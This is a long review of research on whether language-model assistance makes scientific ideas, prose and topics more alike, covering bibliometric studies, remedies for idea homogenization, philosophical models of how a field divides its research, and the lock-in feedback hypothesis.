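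The expert trials can show only so much about current AI, because in the spanning-tree paper a much stronger model than any in those trials supplied an idea that specialists had failed to find. The paper's human authors may also have learned a great deal from simplifying the proof, which requires working out which steps are needed and why. That is close to the reorganizing that was associated with greater understanding in the Groningen experiment.

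This division of work suits mathematics because a proof is correct or incorrect regardless of who thought of it. A biologist can't check a model's explanation for smaller tumours in the same way, because inflammation and a reduced blood supply might both fit all the data.

### Remedies and what researchers have tested them on

Researchers have tested several ways of keeping ideas varied, some on research proposals and others on essays, metaphors or product ideas. None of these tests had researchers write up their own results.

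Kumar and colleagues' work on essays gives some support for using several models, but the evidence on research ideas is less encouraging. When Chen and colleagues gave two companies' models the same earlier studies, the models' ideas were more similar to each other (0.83 on average) than to the human idea (0.72 for one model and 0.78 for the other). A shared style may explain some of this, and both models were fairly small.

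Prompts that ask for variety have worked well for product ideas. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) had models invent fitness products while posing as ordinary people, such as a college student who loves Zumba. The models listed short titles, then revised them to be more different from one another before describing each product. With both techniques, the ideas were more varied than those of human participants.

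Dong and Yakura had less success with personas. They gave three models the backgrounds of their 644 writers and had the models produce metaphors. Every simulated pool of metaphors was less varied than every human one, including the pool from people who had received the model's ideas. Using the first languages of non-native speakers for their personas reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

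The two teams set different tasks, and Dong and Yakura's did not include revising titles. Dong and Yakura also measured variety with embeddings, which can make people's ideas look more varied than they are. Deng and colleagues found that two people's nearly identical tips about eating fruit had an embedding similarity of only 0.37, so they sorted the products into categories instead.

Simpler requests have mostly failed for research ideas. Si and colleagues told the model not to repeat itself, but 95% of its ideas were still duplicates. In Chen and colleagues' tests, having a model reason at length before answering made the results worse, raising the share of ideas about connecting existing work from 50% to 71% for one model and from 52% to 59% for another. Giving the models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts also moved both further from the human pattern.

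Zhong and colleagues found that agents built on one model proposed more varied research when they were assigned topics. The proposals scored 49% for variety when the agents chose their own topics within the field of machine learning systems, and 83% with assigned topics, close to the 85% for published papers. The proposals still rarely matched the solutions that researchers went on to publish.

An author might also hope that a model that knows their background will suggest an idea nobody else receives. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with public information on 95 AI researchers. In a pilot with 24 researchers, two pairs of researchers received nearly the same idea, both times about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis. For the main test, a model wrote detailed profiles of each person's past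 work, tools and unsolved problems, and then suggested research directions.

The profiles alone did not reduce the overlap, so the researchers added a selection step. The model generated five ideas for each person and rated how well each one suited them. A program then chose among them using the score

fit − 0.2 × (similarity to the closest idea already chosen for someone else).

Suppose the model has two possible explanations to offer a biologist, inflammation and blood supply. Inflammation has a fit of 0.80, but its similarity of 0.90 to an idea another laboratory has received lowers its score to 0.62. Blood supply has a fit of 0.77 and a similarity of only 0.40, so it scores 0.69 and the biologist receives that explanation.

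| Information about the researcher | Ideas per researcher | How the program chose | Similarity to the closest other idea | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography and paper titles | 1 | No choice | 0.704 | 0.752 |
| Detailed profile | 1 | No choice | 0.706 | 0.772 |
| Detailed profile | 5 | Best fit | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| Detailed profile | 5 | Fit minus overlap | 0.608 | 0.773 |

Choosing with everyone's ideas in view reduced the overlap with almost no loss of fit. Using a more capable model alone slightly increased the overlap. But a model also judged the fit, and none of the 95 researchers tried a suggestion.

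The method also needs someone who can see which explanations everyone else has received. The head of a laboratory could do this for a small group, but an author working alone with a chatbot can't. If the chatbot's developer did it for a whole field, one company would decide which scientists heard which explanation.

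## Whether published papers have become more alike

Science needs such remedies more urgently if published papers have already become more alike. Most biomedical papers now show traces of language-model use, so a large effect should be visible in the literature. Researchers have looked for one in collections of thousands to millions of papers, but they have reached different conclusions, partly because they measured different things.

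Papers can resemble one another in their words, passages, topics or ideas. Two laboratories' papers on tumour drugs share a topic, cancer. They may also share words, if both laboratories write "underscore" where they would once have written "show", and passages, if both include a paragraph on how inflammation helps tumours grow. They share an idea if both laboratories conclude that their drug works by reducing inflammation. A field can converge in one of these respects but not in the others. If every laboratory began to reach that conclusion, for example, the papers' ideas would become more alike but the range of topics would stay the same.

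### Passages that resemble recent papers

In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) report the clearest sign that papers have become more alike. They searched CORE, a large collection of open-access research, for papers on eight subjects, including astrophysics, medicine and machine learning. For each subject and each year from 2015 to 2025, they compared 300 papers with 3,000 from the previous five years, checking more than 26,000 papers in total.

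Keeping the comparison pool at 3,000 papers matters because the literature is growing. A passage is more likely to have a close match among 30,000 earlier papers than among 3,000, even if the way authors write hasn't changed.

Doron-Arad and Mossel cut the papers into passages of 160 words and compared the passages' embeddings. Two passages matched if their cosine similarity was at least 0.84 and they shared at least six specialized terms. The researchers excluded pairs of passages with five consecutive words in common and pairs of papers with an author in common, so the matches are not copied sentences or authors repeating themselves.

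From 2015 to 2020, an average of 0.432% of a paper's text matched earlier work. By 2025 the average was 1.343%, about three times as high. Most of the increase came from matches appearing in more papers. In 2025, 25.2% of papers contained at least one match, and roughly 5% of the text in those papers matched earlier work. The trend is informative, but the levels mean little because 3,000 papers are a tiny part of any literature and a larger pool would produce more matches.

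The later papers rarely cited the earlier ones. Between 2015 and 2025, the yearly number of matching pairs rose from 290 to 1,310, but the number in which the later paper cited the earlier one rose only from 27 to 36. Most of these authors were probably not paraphrasing a particular paper. They may have relied on the same model or the same conventional way of explaining something.

Doron-Arad and Mossel also tested whether the matching passages made the same point. They had one model summarize each passage in at most 20 words and another compare the summaries. The second model classified 614 pairs as expressing the same idea, 155 from 2015–2020 and 459 from 2021–2025. The yearly average rose 3.55-fold between the two periods, from about 26 pairs to about 92.

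That increase is weaker evidence about ideas than it appears, because the researchers looked for shared ideas only among passages that already matched. With more matches, they would find more shared ideas even if nothing else changed. Only about 6% of the matching pairs with scientific content expressed the same idea.

Doron-Arad and Mossel use "idea" to mean only the main point of a passage. In an example they made up to illustrate the method, two passages both explain how starlight passing through a planet's atmosphere reveals its gases. This is textbook knowledge, and two papers that explain it could report different discoveries. The researchers note that they did not measure how original a paper's main contribution was.

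Another concern is that the papers were the first 300 results of each search, not a random sample. As the literature grows, the first 300 results may fit the search term more closely, and so resemble one another more. But the literature was already growing between 2015 and 2020, when the share of matching text was stable. The increase also appeared among the lower-ranked half of the results in every field except astrophysics.

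The trend also persisted when Doron-Arad and Mossel adjusted for paper length and the mix of publishers, and when they left out passages describing methods. In a second database, Europe PMC, the share of matching text rose from 1.556% to 2.972% across three subjects. The increase is therefore probably real in the fields they sampled, but they did not know which authors used a model.

### Topics in 2.5 million papers

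Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) reach almost the opposite conclusion in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*. They analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and measured topic diversity, or how widely a field's papers spread across subjects. For each field and year, they drew random pairs of papers and calculated the Jensen-Shannon distance between them, based on how often each paper used each scientific term. Two papers with no terms in common have a distance of 1. The average distance is the field's topic diversity for that year.

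In physics and mathematics, topic diversity hardly changed. In computer science, it fell at a nearly constant rate from 2015, then slightly more slowly after 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to researchers concentrating on deep learning and then generative AI. "Language model" rose from the 970th most common term in computer science papers in 2015 to the 28th by 2025.

Topic diversity among the biomedical papers fell faster after 2022, as one would expect if ghostwriting made papers more alike. But the researchers found that many of the terms the papers shared, such as "creative commons", "competing interests" and "data curation", came from standard statements about licences, conflicts of interest and who did what. Journals increasingly print these statements, which make papers on unrelated subjects look similar. Removing 105 such terms eliminated most of the decline.

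In the health sciences, topic diversity still seemed to fall faster after 2022, but the evidence for this disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues left out 2025. In the life sciences, the result was inconclusive. With only three years of data since 2022, the researchers can't rule out a small effect in either field.

### Why an average can miss close matches

The two studies can both be right, because a change that affects only a few pairs of papers would barely change the average distance between papers. Two papers drawn at random from a field have so little in common that the average distance is about 0.98, and the crowding in computer science lowered it by only 0.016 over the decade.

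Suppose a field publishes 100,000 papers in a year, which makes about 5 billion pairs. Now suppose that ghostwriting gives 25,000 of these papers a near twin, so that the distance between the twins is 0.30 instead of 0.98. A quarter of the field's papers would then closely resemble another paper, which anyone would consider a drastic change. But the average distance would fall by only

25,000 × (0.98 − 0.30) / 5,000,000,000 = 0.0000034.

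Bekkerman and colleagues drew 100,000 random pairs of papers for each field and year. A sample of that size would probably not include a single pair of near-identical papers, even if some existed.

Doron-Arad and Mossel instead searched for each passage's closest counterparts, which is the right way to find near-duplicates. They also compared passages, whereas Bekkerman and colleagues compared whole papers. Sharing one paragraph in twenty hardly changes the distance between two whole papers.

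An average is still the better measure of whether a whole field is moving into fewer subjects, and it clearly detected this in computer science. Together, the results suggest that researchers outside computer science study about as wide a range of subjects as before, but more often write passages that resemble someone else's. The title of Bekkerman and colleagues' paper therefore claims more than their measure of topics supports. If most laboratories began to attribute their results to inflammation, a few terms in each discussion section would change, and the average distance between papers would stay close to 0.98.

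### A change that began before ChatGPT

If ChatGPT caused the increase in matching passages, the increase should have started in 2023. Doron-Arad and Mossel tested several starting years and found that a flat line followed by a steady rise from 2021 fitted best.

The averages suggest roughly how much of the rise came too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. If the share of matching text had climbed in five equal steps from 0.432% to 1.343%, it would have averaged 0.98% over 2021–2025, close to the actual 0.976%. On this pattern, about two-fifths of the increase had happened by 2022, and almost all papers from that year or earlier appeared before ChatGPT existed. The single starting year also hides differences between the eight fields, whose trends varied considerably.

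Kosch and colleagues found that the increase began at about the same time at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. They took 25 papers at a time from each year's proceedings, kept the first 2,000 words of each, and counted the four-word phrases that appeared in at least two of the papers. These made up between 0.37% and 0.41% of phrases from 2009 to 2020, and between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025. In 2026 the share fell back to 0.39%.

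Papers for the 2024 CHI conference were due in September 2023, so they were the first CHI papers that ChatGPT could have helped to write. The rise in shared phrases started three conferences earlier and disappeared in the year when authors probably used models most. The vocabulary of individual papers also became more varied over the same period. There is little evidence that models have made the prose of CHI papers more uniform.

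Standard publishing text had misled these researchers too. An early version of their analysis showed shared phrases declining. The publisher's permission notice was in 20 of the 25 papers in one sample from 2020, but in only 6% of the papers from 2019. Any study of similarity in published papers has to remove such text first, because publishers change it at particular times, which can create a trend unrelated to authors.

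It is unclear why the convergence began in 2021. Doron-Arad and Mossel suggest that online access leads researchers to the same papers, that disciplines reward familiar framing, and that language models have sped up a convergence already in progress. But online access and disciplinary habits are much older than 2021, so they don't explain the timing. The pandemic gave researchers in medicine and psychology a common subject, but it probably doesn't explain why papers on quantum computing became more alike.

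Bekkerman and colleagues found that computer science papers increasingly follow the same plan. The share with seven standard sections in the same order, from abstract to references, grew from 1% in 2015 to 19% in 2025. This trend started well before 2022, so language models aren't needed to explain it.

Language models could have contributed to the rise in similarity even though it began before authors used them. Without models, the rise might have levelled off in 2023. To test that, researchers have to separate papers written with a model from papers written without one.

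### Papers that show signs of a model

Liang and colleagues found a modest link between language-model use in computer science abstracts and how closely those abstracts resembled others. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a model had modified an estimated 23.0% of sentences in the half of abstracts most similar to their nearest neighbour in September 2024, and 18.7% in the other half. Models may have made the abstracts more alike, or researchers in crowded areas, who compete to publish first, may use models more.

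Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, compared 69,209 papers in health informatics, the study of how medicine uses data and computers. They trained a program to tell original abstracts from versions that a model had rewritten, then used it to sort the papers published since ChatGPT's release. The papers it classified as model-assisted each covered fewer topics, and their titles and abstracts were more like those of a typical paper on the same topics.

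The method alone could produce this apparent convergence. The program identifies model-assisted papers by the wording of their abstracts, and the researchers measured closeness with embeddings of titles and those same abstracts. Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment on student essays showed that a model's edits can move many texts in a common direction. If polishing does this to abstracts, their embeddings would move towards the centre without any change in the research.

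The model-assisted papers also more often had a first author from a country where English is not the main language, and the comparison did not adjust for this. Feng and colleagues caution that a paper can sound typical of its field and still contain a new method or result, and that a more focused abstract may simply be clearer.

### Novelty in information systems journals

Safari and Babaei (2026), in *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT*, compared two groups of authors who probably benefit from a language model to different degrees, rather than trying to identify individual papers written with one. Of the 13,847 articles they studied from 2020 to 2025, 5,433 had a first author at an institution in a country where English is not the dominant language.

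Each article's novelty score measured how far its title and abstract were from the ten closest articles of the previous two years. Before 2023, articles from the non-English-speaking countries scored about 0.20 standard deviations higher than the others. Afterwards, that gap shrank by 0.176 standard deviations and almost closed. A fall of that size would move an average article down about seven places in a ranking of 100.

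The result held when Safari and Babaei adjusted for the number of authors, the first author's seniority and the journal. It was less certain when they followed only authors who had published both before and after 2022, because far fewer articles remained.

The researchers also had to rescale the scores within each year, because every article's nearest neighbours get closer as the literature grows. They can therefore show that the two groups became more alike, but not whether novelty in the field rose or fell overall.

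Language editing could account for much of this. An unusual phrase can make an abstract seem distant from its neighbours even if the idea is ordinary. If authors in non-English-speaking countries now have a model replace such phrases, their novelty scores would fall while their ideas stayed the same. Dalaman and colleagues saw a similar convergence in vocabulary between native and non-native speakers. But these authors may also be accepting a model's framing along with its English, and titles and abstracts alone can't show which happened.

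### More papers and less informative prose

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how authors' output changed after those authors apparently started using a model. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted to three repositories between January 2018 and June 2024. Like Feng and colleagues, they inferred model use from the wording of abstracts. They counted an author as a user from the first paper that showed clear signs of model use, and compared the author's output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who showed no such signs.

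| Repository | Main subjects | Increase in papers per author |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 36.2% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 52.9% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 59.8% |

The increase also varied with the author's background, which the researchers guessed from names and institutions. It ranged from 23.7% for authors on arXiv with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for authors on bioRxiv with Asian names at institutions in Asia. This makes sense if models save the most time for people who find English hard to write.

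These figures probably overstate the effect of the models. Model use can be detected only in papers that an author posts, so productive authors have more chances of being detected. Researchers may also have started using a model because they had several papers to finish. Kusumegi and colleagues ran many checks and found an increase in each, but they say they have not established causation.

Higher output could make the literature more repetitive if authors now write two papers about work that would once have filled one. This can't easily explain Doron-Arad and Mossel's result, though, because they excluded pairs of papers that shared an author.

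Kusumegi and colleagues also examined whether a paper's prose is still a clue to its quality. They scored the writing's complexity by sentence and word length, and checked whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a journal or conference by June 2024. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of language-model use, but a lower chance among papers with them.

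The preprints had at most 18 months to get published, which is short in many fields. But the researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and publication delays could not have affected those scores.

They interpret this to mean that complex prose used to reflect an author's care, and that a model can now produce it for weak research too. But models tend to write complex prose, so among papers written with a model, the most complex may be those in which it wrote the most. Reviewers could have rejected these because the research was weaker or because they disliked the style. Under either explanation, complex prose is no longer a good sign in papers written with a model.

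Strong and weak papers sound more alike, much as the weakest and strongest student essays did after a model had edited them. Measures of topics and passages would miss this convergence. A reviewer has to look harder at the data and the argument to tell strong papers from weak ones.

### What authors read and cite

Kusumegi and colleagues found that language models broaden the research people read, rather than directing everyone to the same famous papers. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its Bing search engine. The researchers compared which arXiv documents people opened from Bing before and after that date, using people who came from Google as a control group. After the change, Bing users opened books at a 26.3% higher rate and found newer documents with fewer citations.

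This comparison is stronger than most because it doesn't rely on detecting model-written text. It also covers everyone who came from Bing, not only people who chose to use the chatbot, so differences between adopters and non-adopters are less likely to explain the change. It holds only if Bing and Google users would otherwise have kept behaving alike, and it measures what people opened, not what they read or used.

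The reference lists of authors who seemed to have adopted a model changed in the same direction. These authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer on average and had slightly fewer citations. Feng and colleagues likewise found that model-assisted papers in health informatics had longer reference lists covering a wider range of topics.

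The trend across whole fields is less consistent. According to Bekkerman and colleagues, the average reference list in the health sciences grew by about 0.9 references a year until 2022 and by 2.6 a year afterwards. In computer science, where authors adopted models early and heavily, growth slowed from 2.1 references a year to 0.4.

A paper can cite a wider range of work without its ideas becoming more varied. The health informatics papers drew on more varied references even though their abstracts were closer to the typical paper in their field. A biologist could ask a model for literature on the inflammation explanation and receive excellent references from immunology, pharmacology and veterinary medicine, all supporting the explanation the model had suggested. Feng and colleagues add that some of the extra citations may be only loosely related to the claims they are cited for.

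Kusumegi and colleagues' data on reading and citing end in June 2024, before models could search the literature at length and write a report on it. Authors who use these tools may now cite differently.

### AI as a research tool

A prominent warning that AI narrows science concerns AI used in research, not in writing. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences since 1980. They identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75%, that used AI, for example to classify images or find patterns in measurements. Most of the methods are much older than ChatGPT.

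Scientists who used AI in this way published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But as a group, their papers covered a narrower range of topics. The researchers represented papers as embeddings and measured the diameter of the region that a batch of papers occupied. The diameter was 4.63% smaller for papers using AI than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that their authors were working on the same problem without building on each other's results.

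Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that science studies, but their comparison supports only the claim that papers using AI cover a narrower range than an equal number of papers that don't. Papers using AI are too small a share of the literature to make the whole 4.63% narrower by themselves, unless AI work drew researchers away from subjects that nobody else then took up.

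The concentration likely occurs because AI methods need data, so researchers apply them where data are plentiful. A language model can ghostwrite as fluently about a subject with little data as about any other. The study identified AI use from titles and abstracts, and acknowledges that this misses uses not mentioned there, which would include most ghostwriting. Its result therefore can't show what happens when a model writes the discussion section.

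An AI tool can also widen research by supplying missing data. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts proteins' three-dimensional structures. After its predictions became available, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown grew by 15–40% relative to research on proteins with a known structure. Early-stage drug development has not yet shifted in the same way.

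Research as a whole appears to have spread out since 2022. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that individual scientists now publish in a wider range of fields. The entropy of their papers across fields rose from 0.55 in 2022 to 0.71 in 2025. If the researchers used natural logarithms, that is an increase from about 1.7 to 2.0 effective fields per scientist. Papers in major fields also became more evenly spread over about 3,000 topics. The analysis is descriptive and doesn't show that language models caused either change.

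Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that language models may make another discipline's jargon easier to handle, so the models could plausibly help with such moves. The same help might make passages more alike. A chemist who writes about immunology for the first time and has a model explain the background will probably publish the standard account. Scientists could then cover more topics while writing more passages that resemble other people's, as the two sets of results seem to show.

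### Tracing the changes to language models

None of these studies had records of authors using a model to write. Some inferred model use from the text, and the others compared years or groups of authors.

| Study | What it compares | Model use in writing | Main things it controls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doron-Arad and Mossel | Passages, and ideas within matching passages | Not observed | Size of the comparison pool, paper length, publisher |
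| Bekkerman and colleagues | Words and topics | Not observed | Earlier trends, standard publishing text |
| Kosch and colleagues | Words and shared phrases | Not observed | Number and length of papers, standard publishing text |
| Safari and Babaei | Titles and abstracts, mixing topic and wording | Not observed | Seniority, number of authors, journal |
| Feng and colleagues | Topics, abstracts and references | Inferred from abstracts | Publication before or after ChatGPT |
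| Kusumegi and colleagues | Output, complexity of prose and citations | Inferred from abstracts | Author's earlier output, field, date |
| Hao and colleagues | Topics | Not observed, only AI used in the research | Discipline |

Inferring model use from an abstract's wording works reasonably well for studying how many papers people write or what they cite, because neither depends directly on that wording. It works badly for studying similarity, because a program that looks for typical model prose will tend to select texts that resemble one another. It will also miss authors who took an idea from a model and wrote it up themselves, and Doshi and Hauser's experiment showed that ideas can converge this way.

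Mathematicians increasingly disclose whether a model helped with a paper's content. If authors did this reliably, researchers could compare the ideas in papers that report such help with the ideas in papers that report none. They would still have to allow for the possibility that authors ask models for ideas mostly on certain kinds of problem.

Measuring ideas directly, instead of inferring them from the similarity of texts, would also help. Researchers could collect every paper from the past ten years that tries to explain how one type of tumour drug works, label the explanation each paper favours, and calculate the effective number of explanations for each year. They would need to check the evidence available at the time, because biologists also come to agree when one explanation turns out to be right.

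## How similar drafts could narrow a field

Having fewer explanations would be a sign of progress if biologists agreed on inflammation because the evidence favoured it, but a loss if they had stopped testing the alternatives too early. Philosophers of science were studying how much disagreement a field needs long before language models existed, and their work helps show when similar drafts would do harm.

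### Why a field may need people to pursue different ideas

In a 1990 paper on what he called the division of cognitive labour, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a field may do best if some of its members work on a theory that most of them consider wrong. But a scientist who follows the evidence has no reason to work on that theory.

Suppose ten laboratories want to know how the tumour drug works. They all think there is a 60% chance that it reduces inflammation and a 40% chance that it cuts off the tumour's blood supply. A laboratory working on the right explanation has a 30% chance of proving it. If all ten work on inflammation, the chance that the field finds the answer is

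0.6 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) = 58%.

If six work on inflammation and four on blood supply, it is

0.6 × (1 − 0.7⁶) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7⁴) = 83%.

The last few laboratories to join the crowd add almost nothing, because the others would probably have found the proof without them. They would be much more useful studying blood supply, even though they think it is the less likely explanation.

Kitcher's solution relied on self-interest. He and the philosopher Michael Strevens suggest that science already encourages a good division of labour by rewarding whoever succeeds first, according to Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In the example, if all ten laboratories work on inflammation, each has about a 6% chance of being first with the proof, while one that switched to blood supply would have a 12% chance. Laboratories would gain by switching until three were working on blood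 supply, which would give the field an 81% chance of finding the answer.

Zollman objects that this solution requires scientists to seek a prize by pursuing a theory they believe is false. He looks for a way to keep a field varied when all its members work on what they think is best.

### A model in which sharing results leads a field astray

Zollman begins with four medical researchers, A to D, who can use an old treatment or a new one. They know how well the old treatment works, and using it teaches them nothing about the new one. The new treatment is better, but only C and D believe that, so only they try it.

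Both are unlucky, and each gets a disappointing result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each such result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. D starts with a probability of 0.66, or odds of 1.94 to 1. The two results reduce the odds to 0.86 to 1, a probability of 0.46.

| Researcher | Initial probability that the new treatment is better | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own result, if any |
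|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

When the researchers share their results, all four end up below 0.5 and use the old treatment. Nobody collects more data on the new one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D had not heard about C's result, D would have tried the new treatment again and might have found that it was better.

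Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In one arrangement, the researchers formed a circle and saw only their two neighbours' results. In another, one member of the circle was also connected to everyone else, and in a third, everyone saw everyone's results. The circle settled on the better treatment most often. The fully connected group did so least often but was much faster. In a small, fully connected group, everyone sees a run of unlucky results at once, whereas in a circle those results discourage only a few people and the others keep testing.

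A chatbot that every biologist consults resembles the researcher in Zollman's model who is connected to everyone. But the researchers in that model share new experimental results, whereas a chatbot that drafts a discussion section mostly passes on an interpretation. Biologists who use the same chatbot could therefore end up with less varied ideas without learning faster from one another's data.

Research on peptic ulcers is a well-known example of a field dropping a correct idea. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers abandoned the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers. They later revived it and discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause. In the usual account, they abandoned it because one large study found no bacteria in the stomach, which would fit Zollman's model well. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) re-examines that account through a digital analysis of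 texts, so the case is not a settled example of the model.

### How much the result depends on the numbers

In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, a difference that is very hard to detect. He wrote that the three arrangements would rank in the same order whatever the numbers. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wide range of values and found that the circle's advantage often disappeared.

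When ten researchers each treated 1,000 patients per round and the new treatment worked 51% of the time, the circle was less than two percentage points more reliable than the fully connected group. From 52.5% upwards, there was no difference. The number of researchers also mattered. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rate of 50.1%, the fully connected group reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the circle did so in every run, but the circle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

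Limiting communication therefore helps only on hard problems, where there are few researchers, little data or theories that perform almost equally well. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the fully connected group to be more reliable in these simulations. But they argue that the models are too simple to show which real fields resemble which settings. Research on a tumour drug could meet the conditions if a dozen laboratories each test a few dozen mice and the two explanations predict similar results.

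Later work has not produced a general rule. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) concludes that there is no clear-cut answer even to whether more connections are good or bad. He describes an experiment by Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson in which people in a partly connected group made smaller errors than people in a fully connected one, but other models and experiments have given different results.

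The claim that variety helps a field has stronger support than the claim that isolation does. In a draft of their paper, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) argue against recommending less communication, but they consider the value of temporary diversity robust across models. The diversity has to be temporary because a field also suffers if it tests a bad theory for too long. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* argues that the mechanisms that keep scientists' approaches varied can also delay agreement on a successful theory.

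In these models, diversity means people test different things. Twelve papers with the same paragraph about inflammation would not cause this kind of harm if half the laboratories went on to study blood vessels.

### The argument that AI creates monocultures

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) warns that AI could produce two kinds of scientific monoculture. The term comes from farming, where growing a single crop is efficient but lets one disease destroy the whole field.

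A monoculture of knowing forms when scientists favour the questions and methods that suit a tool. Messeri and Crockett give an example that doesn't involve AI. When social scientists began to run more studies online, questionnaires became more common than measurements of behaviour because they are easier to put on a website, though nobody had decided that they were better evidence.

A monoculture of knowers forms when one perspective replaces many. Scientists' backgrounds and training influence what they ask and which answers satisfy them. The perspective built into an AI tool comes from its developers and training data. As the two researchers told Scientific American, people who think in different ways are more likely to spot a false assumption in a problem they are working on.

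Messeri and Crockett also argue that scientists may not notice the narrowing. They call one such error the illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those their tools can test. The biologist might ask a model for possible explanations, receive five, rule out four and feel the search was thorough. If the model never listed blood supply, the biologist would have no sign that anything was missing.

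Their article is a forecast based on earlier research in psychology and the social study of science, and they did not measure whether monocultures were forming. It is mainly about AI that searches the literature, stands in for research participants, analyses data or judges papers. Drafting is not one of these roles, so the argument applies to ghostwriting only if similar text leads to similar research.

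### From similar drafts to similar research

Similar drafts would narrow a field in several steps. At first, only the drafts would be alike. For example, most laboratories' discussion sections might mention inflammation. Experiments with groups of writers support this step, although published papers began sharing more matching passages before ChatGPT existed.

Next, the papers begin to frame the problem alike. Instead of asking how the drug works, authors ask how it reduces inflammation. A new doctoral student who reads these papers may assume that the drug works by reducing inflammation, even if each author meant this as a suggestion. The evidence for this step is indirect. Essay writers took up topics from an assistant's suggestions and wrote about them in their own words. When models were asked for research ideas, their descriptions of gaps in the literature varied much less than those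 in published papers. But nobody has followed a group of scientists to see whether a model's framing spreads from their papers to their colleagues' thinking.

Finally, laboratories choose similar experiments. They buy equipment to measure inflammation, and nobody applies for money to study blood vessels. The field resembles Zollman's four researchers only at this stage, since they collected no data on the treatment they had given up. The biologists might still recover more easily. Zollman notes that his researchers get stuck because they learn nothing about the new treatment by using the old one. If a drug that blocks inflammation did not slow the tumours, laboratories would have a reason to look for another explanation.

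Even when scientists write their papers unaided, AI research tools can lead them to study similar problems by steering them towards questions with plenty of data. *AI won't fix a broken system*, an article in The Biologist, warns that the neglected questions may include some of the most important ones.

### Models that learn from papers they helped to write

A shared tendency towards one explanation could also grow over time. Developers train new language models on recent text, and most biomedical papers now show traces of model use. If today's models tend to suggest inflammation and authors accept the suggestion, the next models will be trained on more papers that give that explanation.

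*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of such a loop. A group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity, and each keeps taking measurements that contain random errors. In each round, they tell a language model their current estimates, and the language model pools them and reports the result. They then combine this report with their own measurements.

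Their mistake is to treat the report as independent evidence when it already contains their own earlier opinions. They count those opinions twice, pass the result to the model, and count them again in the next round. The outcome depends on the number of users, n, on how much weight the model gives each user's belief (λ₁) and on how much weight users give the model's (λ₂). A weight of 1 means taking a belief at face value. The group becomes locked in to a false estimate if

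n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

This product multiplies the weight of old opinions each time they pass from the users to the model and back. If it is 0.9, they have about 35% of their original weight after ten trips, and new measurements gradually correct any error. If it is 1.1, they have 2.6 times their original weight after ten trips. Because measurements arrive at a steady rate, the old opinions increasingly outweigh them, and the group becomes ever more confident in an estimate that early errors helped to determine.

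With 100 users, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1. Even so, there are several reasons to doubt that lock-in is almost inevitable. The proof shows only that the group will not settle on exactly the right value, so the error could be small. Qiu, He and colleagues point out that people may give less weight to each opinion as a group grows. They also leave out other influences on beliefs, such as fact-checking and what a model can learn without relying on human opinion. A computer-checked proof, for example, is valid no matter how many papers have repeated a mistaken claim.

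The team also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, playing people with opinions on a subject such as population decline. In each round, they consulted another copy, which they believed was an expert but which only summarized their own opinions. On all four subjects, the group ended up close to one extreme. The simulation shows that the loop can work in ordinary language as well as in equations, but the design strongly favored that result because the simulated people received no new evidence and the researchers had told them how much to trust the expert.

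Qiu, He and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between ChatGPT models and 167,062 users over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages. This variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three model version changes they could study.

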